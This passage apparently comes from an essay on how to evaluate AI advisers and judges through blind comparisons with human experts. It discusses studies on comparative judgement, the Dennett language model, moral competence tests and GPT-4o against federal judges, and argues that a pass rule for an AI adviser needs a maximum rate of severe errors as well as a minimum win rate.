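The results for p-values and algebra support the method, though not very precisely. With 20 students, the interval around 0.46 runs from about 0.02 to 0.75. Bisson and colleagues blame the established test for the method's apparent failure in calculus. The test's questions had an internal consistency of only 0.40, which suggests that they did not all measure the same thing. Scores on it also had almost no relation to students' school mathematics grades, whereas the comparative scores correlated with those grades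 at 0.44. This separate evidence makes the explanation reasonable. Without it, the method could not fail the check, because a researcher could credit the method when the two measures agree and blame the other test when they don't.

For the calculus answers, one of three groups of judges received notes on what makes a good explanation. That group's ranking correlated with the other groups' rankings at 0.80 and 0.85, while the rankings of the two groups without notes correlated with each other at 0.90. The differences were not significant, so the judges apparently already shared a standard and did not need the notes.

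It is less clear what that standard was. On all three topics, the comparative scores correlated more strongly with students' general results than with the test of that topic. The judges may have been recognising able students or fluent writers. Bisson and colleagues found no significant link between an explanation's score and its length, which they estimated from the size of the scanned file. But all three correlations were positive, averaging about 0.17, with an interval that only just includes zero.

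A check is stronger if it also shows that the scores do not follow a quality the judges should ignore. Jones, Inglis and colleagues (2013) tried the method on children's understanding of fractions. In slides on this research, Jones (2018) reports that mathematical achievement predicted the comparative scores, while skill at ordering fractions did not. This suggests that the judges judged more than procedural skill. However, the analyses covered only 15 older and 10 younger children, so they could easily have missed a link with procedural skill.

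Advice and legal judgement have no established test to compare judges' ratings with, but a researcher can check whether the judges rank people in the expected order, as MYCIN's evaluators did by including a medical student. In a second experiment in *Discerning What Matters*, 586 members of the public compared how professional philosophers, untrained people and six language models answered questions about 12 new moral scenarios. Contrary to the expected order, they rated the philosophers no higher than the untrained people. Perhaps philosophers reason no better about everyday problems, or lay judges can't see the difference. For each scenario, the researchers entered the best answer from each group, and they had more lay answers to choose from, which may also have narrowed the gap.

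A method that works well on students may still fail on machines. A student who does not understand p-values will find it hard to write a clear page about them, so a judge can treat clarity as a sign of understanding. Clarity may be a much weaker sign for a language model, because it has learned from many clear pages about p-values. Researchers would need to repeat the check with machine answers, for example by asking the model to apply the idea to an unfamiliar problem as well as explain it.

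### Creativity as whatever suitable judges agree on

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. In her consensual assessment technique, people who know the field rate a set of products, such as collages or poems, relative to one another. They see the products in different random orders and receive no definition of creativity. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether they are treating "creative" as a synonym for "well made".

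Studies of advice could borrow that last step by asking judges to choose the answer that shows better judgement and then, separately, the better-written answer. If the two choices matched in nearly every pair, the researcher would have little reason to think the first question measured anything except writing. Lay judges can separate at least some qualities, since they gave GPT-4 a much bigger lead over the philosophy undergraduates for intelligence than for virtue.

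Amabile's definition doesn't settle who counts as a suitable observer. Trained writers and general readers chose differently between the same literary excerpts, and under her definition each group would set its own standard. A researcher who recruits a panel is therefore also choosing what "better" means. For a role such as law teacher or doctor, there is a good case for letting the profession set the standard, since it already decides whom to admit.

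### When the better answer is the unusual one

If the better answer is the one that most of a profession prefers, anyone who disagrees with the profession will usually lose. Suppose nine in ten contracts professors think courts should enforce a certain kind of promise, and the tenth has an excellent argument that they should not. If judges choose the answer whose conclusion they share, she will win about one comparison in ten. A colleague who reached the same conclusion out of confusion would do just as well. A machine that always gave the mainstream answer would beat both, even if it never produced an original idea.

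Defenders of the method can reply that most roles require a competent grasp of the accepted view before they require originality. A first-year student needs to know how courts treat the promise now. A tutor who teaches only her own theory serves the student badly even if the theory is right, and a lower-court judge must often apply precedents she would have decided differently. A thoughtful dissenter also knows the view she rejects, so she should be able to answer ordinary questions about it about as well as her colleagues can.

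The reply is weaker for people who work in a group. Suppose a manuscript has ten flaws. Reviewers A and B both find the same six, and C finds the other four. A and B would each beat C in a comparison, so an editor who chose reviewers by win rate would pick A and B and learn about only six flaws. Choosing A and C would reveal all ten. AI reviewers raise the same problem because their criticisms overlap so much.

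Researchers can reduce the penalty for dissent by asking judges two questions about each pair of answers: whose conclusion they share, and which answer they would rather see from someone in the role. If an author keeps winning among judges who reject her conclusion, those judges are probably responding to her reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar recommend a similar change for moral questions. They argue that reasonable people hold different moral views, so no single set of verdicts can serve as an answer key, and that evaluators should instead assess whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent.

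### Dennett's answers and four imitations

Judges can pick a more typical version of a philosopher's views over his own answer. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, whose Martian thought experiment Afrouzi adapted. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each question from the model without picking the best. Participants saw all five answers and tried to identify Dennett's, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

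Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well short of the 80% that the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, while ordinary research participants were near chance. Picking one answer out of five is harder than choosing between two, however. If the experts were equally likely to fall for any of the four machine answers, their success rate in a straight choice between Dennett and one machine answer would be about

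$$\frac{0.51}{0.51 + 0.49/4} \approx 0.81$$

So the experts could usually tell Dennett from the model, and the result is less impressive for the machine than 51% suggests.

On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the machine's answers than Dennett's. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe one of these machine answers as a standard talking point. Experts looking for what Dennett usually says will tend to choose such an answer, but Dennett was free to say something new. A blind comparison that asked which answer was better could also penalise originality.

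The model's success is some evidence that it had picked up what Dennett thinks about these questions, but much weaker evidence that it held his view. Someone who holds a view gives compatible answers to a repeated question and can apply the view to cases nobody has raised before. The model gave four answers to each question, and some were badly wrong. A person who answered like that would not seem to have a settled position. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also say that the model has no opinions.

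Philosophers disagree about whether more consistent answers would be enough to show that there is a view behind them. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a reliable way to predict what it does. On his account, ten short answers are too little behaviour to go on. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine, later known as Blockhead, for which a large and clever team had written an answer to anything a judge might ask. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that Blockhead looks up its replies and does not understand the questions. If Block is right, good answers alone can never prove that there is a view behind them.

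Language models don't store a list of finished answers as Blockhead does. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) reports that Google searches failed to find many of the more striking phrases from philosophical conversations with language models. It argues that if those words are not the models' own, it is unclear whose they are. But a newly worded sentence can still express a very familiar position.

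Some roles don't require the author of an answer to hold a view. A tutor can explain Dennett's theory of free will accurately while rejecting it. But when a client pushes back, an adviser has to tell a good objection from mere persistence. Researchers could test this by having some clients give a good reason for objecting and others a bad one, then counting how often the adviser changes the advice in each group.

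### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes similar tests for moral questions. It defines moral performance as the ability to give morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as the ability to do so on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Blind comparisons of moral advice measure performance. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that a system can perform well without understanding. He doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but says future ones might.

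The distinction matters in practice. Suppose a model recommends giving a kidney to a patient because published discussions of similar cases favour patients like her. It will do well until a hospital describes a case in which an unusual fact makes the opposite recommendation right. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well once many people rely on it.

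They recommend questions that the model is unlikely to have met in training. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They would also vary the details of each case, including some that matter morally and some that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it hides a surprise party, while the day of the week should make no difference.

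Suppose two systems each give the recommendation that experts favour in 90 of 100 transplant cases. Researchers then write two new versions of every case. One changes a medical fact so that the experts' recommendation reverses, and the other changes only the weekday. The first system reverses its recommendation in 85 of the medical rewrites and 3 of the weekday rewrites. The second reverses its recommendation in 40 of the medical rewrites and 20 of the weekday rewrites. Judges who saw only the original cases might rate the systems as equally good, even though the second often responds to the wrong details.

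A model's answers sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the facts of the case. May and his co-authors cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short reply in their own words. Researchers should therefore also repeat the unchanged case in several formats to learn how often the recommendation changes anyway.

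An adviser has to notice the right facts before it can respond to them. In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took moral scenarios from everyday stories, removed the morally loaded language and left in irrelevant details. Three of the six models then did significantly worse than untrained people at identifying what mattered morally. On this task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated win rate against untrained people was about 41%, compared with 53% for the ready-made cases in the first experiment. The two experiments used different human answers and different judges, so the change in scenarios may not explain the whole drop. The intervals around these estimates are also probably too narrow, because each experiment had only 12 scenarios. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may notice more.

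Tests that vary the facts still face the problem of consensus, since somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. But people may agree that the weekday is irrelevant even when they disagree about who should get the kidney. Another objection, from Stanford University's course notes *Moral evaluations*, is that people might not pass if held to the same standard. The natural response is to give the varied cases to people who already hold the role and use their results as the human baseline.

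### Sympathy and precedent in the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges. They gave it a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to the judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision was either consistent with precedent or not.

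GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, whereas the court judges were influenced at the margins by how sympathetic the defendant was. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes Posner's April 2026 lecture on this work. He also reported an experiment on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Court judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error.

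If a defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether an appeal should succeed, GPT-4o did better than the court judges on the war crimes case as a test of competence, because it responded to the relevant fact and ignored the irrelevant one. Posner is less impressed, pointing out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asking his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. On this view, an experienced court judge knows that no rule anticipates every case, and that sympathy can be a sign that strict application would be unjust. A *Washington Post* column that the law school quotes in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom, and that these may be the same thing.

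The experiment cannot show which of these readings is right. A court judge who uses sympathy wisely would let it count only where the law leaves room. A biased one would favour the likeable defendant even where the law is clear. To tell them apart, an experiment would need many cases, some with clear law and some without, and different kinds of sympathetic fact. A defendant's remorse may bear on his punishment, for example, but his good looks never should. This experiment used one case, and with about eight court judges for each version, it could detect only a fairly large effect of sympathy.

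GPT-4o followed a rule without being distracted, which is part of a court judge's job. Judgement also includes recognising when a rule does not fit, and consistent rule-following in one appeal is no evidence of that ability. The court judges' response to sympathy is not good evidence of it either, because they may simply have been biased.

A blind comparison of written opinions might have missed the difference. Posner observes that an opinion gives the official account of a decision, which may not be how the court judge reached it. A court judge swayed by sympathy will still write an opinion full of precedents, and language models learn law largely from such opinions. He also warns that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision, a point close to Afrouzi's objection. Two opinions can read equally well even if one author would have ruled the other way for a less likeable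 defendant. A researcher has to change the defendant and ask for a new decision to discover that.

### Winning 75% of comparisons and still being unfit

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are. Suppose a housing charity compares a machine with a human adviser on 1,000 letters from tenants. Judges prefer the machine's answer for 750 of them. For another 240, the human's answer is slightly better. In the remaining 10, the machine tells tenants to ignore a court date, a kind of mistake the human adviser never makes, and they lose their homes.

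The machine has won 75% of its 1,000 comparisons. But suppose that losing a home is 100 times as bad as getting the slightly worse of two ordinary answers. If we count the difference between two ordinary answers as one unit, the tenants gain 750 units from the machine's wins, then lose 240 from its ordinary defeats and 1,000 from the 10 answers that lead to a lost home. As a group, they are 490 units worse off than if the human had answered every letter.

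More generally, let $w$ be the machine's win rate and $K$ the cost of a severe error relative to an ordinary loss. If the human makes no severe errors, the machine's advantage disappears when the share of its answers that contain one reaches

$$s = \frac{2w - 1}{K - 1}$$

With $w = 0.75$ and $K = 100$, that is about 5 answers in 1,000. For a machine that won 95% of its comparisons, the limit is still only about 9 in 1,000, so even a very high win rate cannot make up for many severe errors. If the human makes severe errors too, the limit applies roughly to how many more the machine makes. The machine may make fewer, as it may have done in the study of contracts professors, where judges flagged the professors' answers as harmful more than three times as often as the machine's.

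Ordinary comparative tests are far too small to measure the rate of rare, severe errors. If 1% of a machine's answers contain a severe error, a 40-question test will include none about two-thirds of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, a researcher needs about 600 different questions answered without a severe error. If judges notice only half of these errors, the researcher needs about 1,200.

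The choice of questions can also cause judges to miss severe errors. Kilov and colleagues cite research in which language models did better than people on sets of ethical questions but made basic moral mistakes that people rarely make. Professionals who write questions concentrate on what their colleagues find difficult. Few would check whether an adviser knows that a tenant must go to court, because no human adviser would get it wrong. Researchers can look for such gaps by paying people to find questions that the machine answers disastrously. This search can show that such errors exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

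A machine's errors may also affect more people. Advisers in ten offices will usually make different mistakes, whereas a model that all ten use may repeat the same mistake for every tenant with a similar letter. However, correcting the model once could fix the problem in every office. A pass rule for this role should therefore include a maximum rate of severe errors as well as a minimum win rate, and the charity should keep checking for repeated mistakes after it starts using the model.
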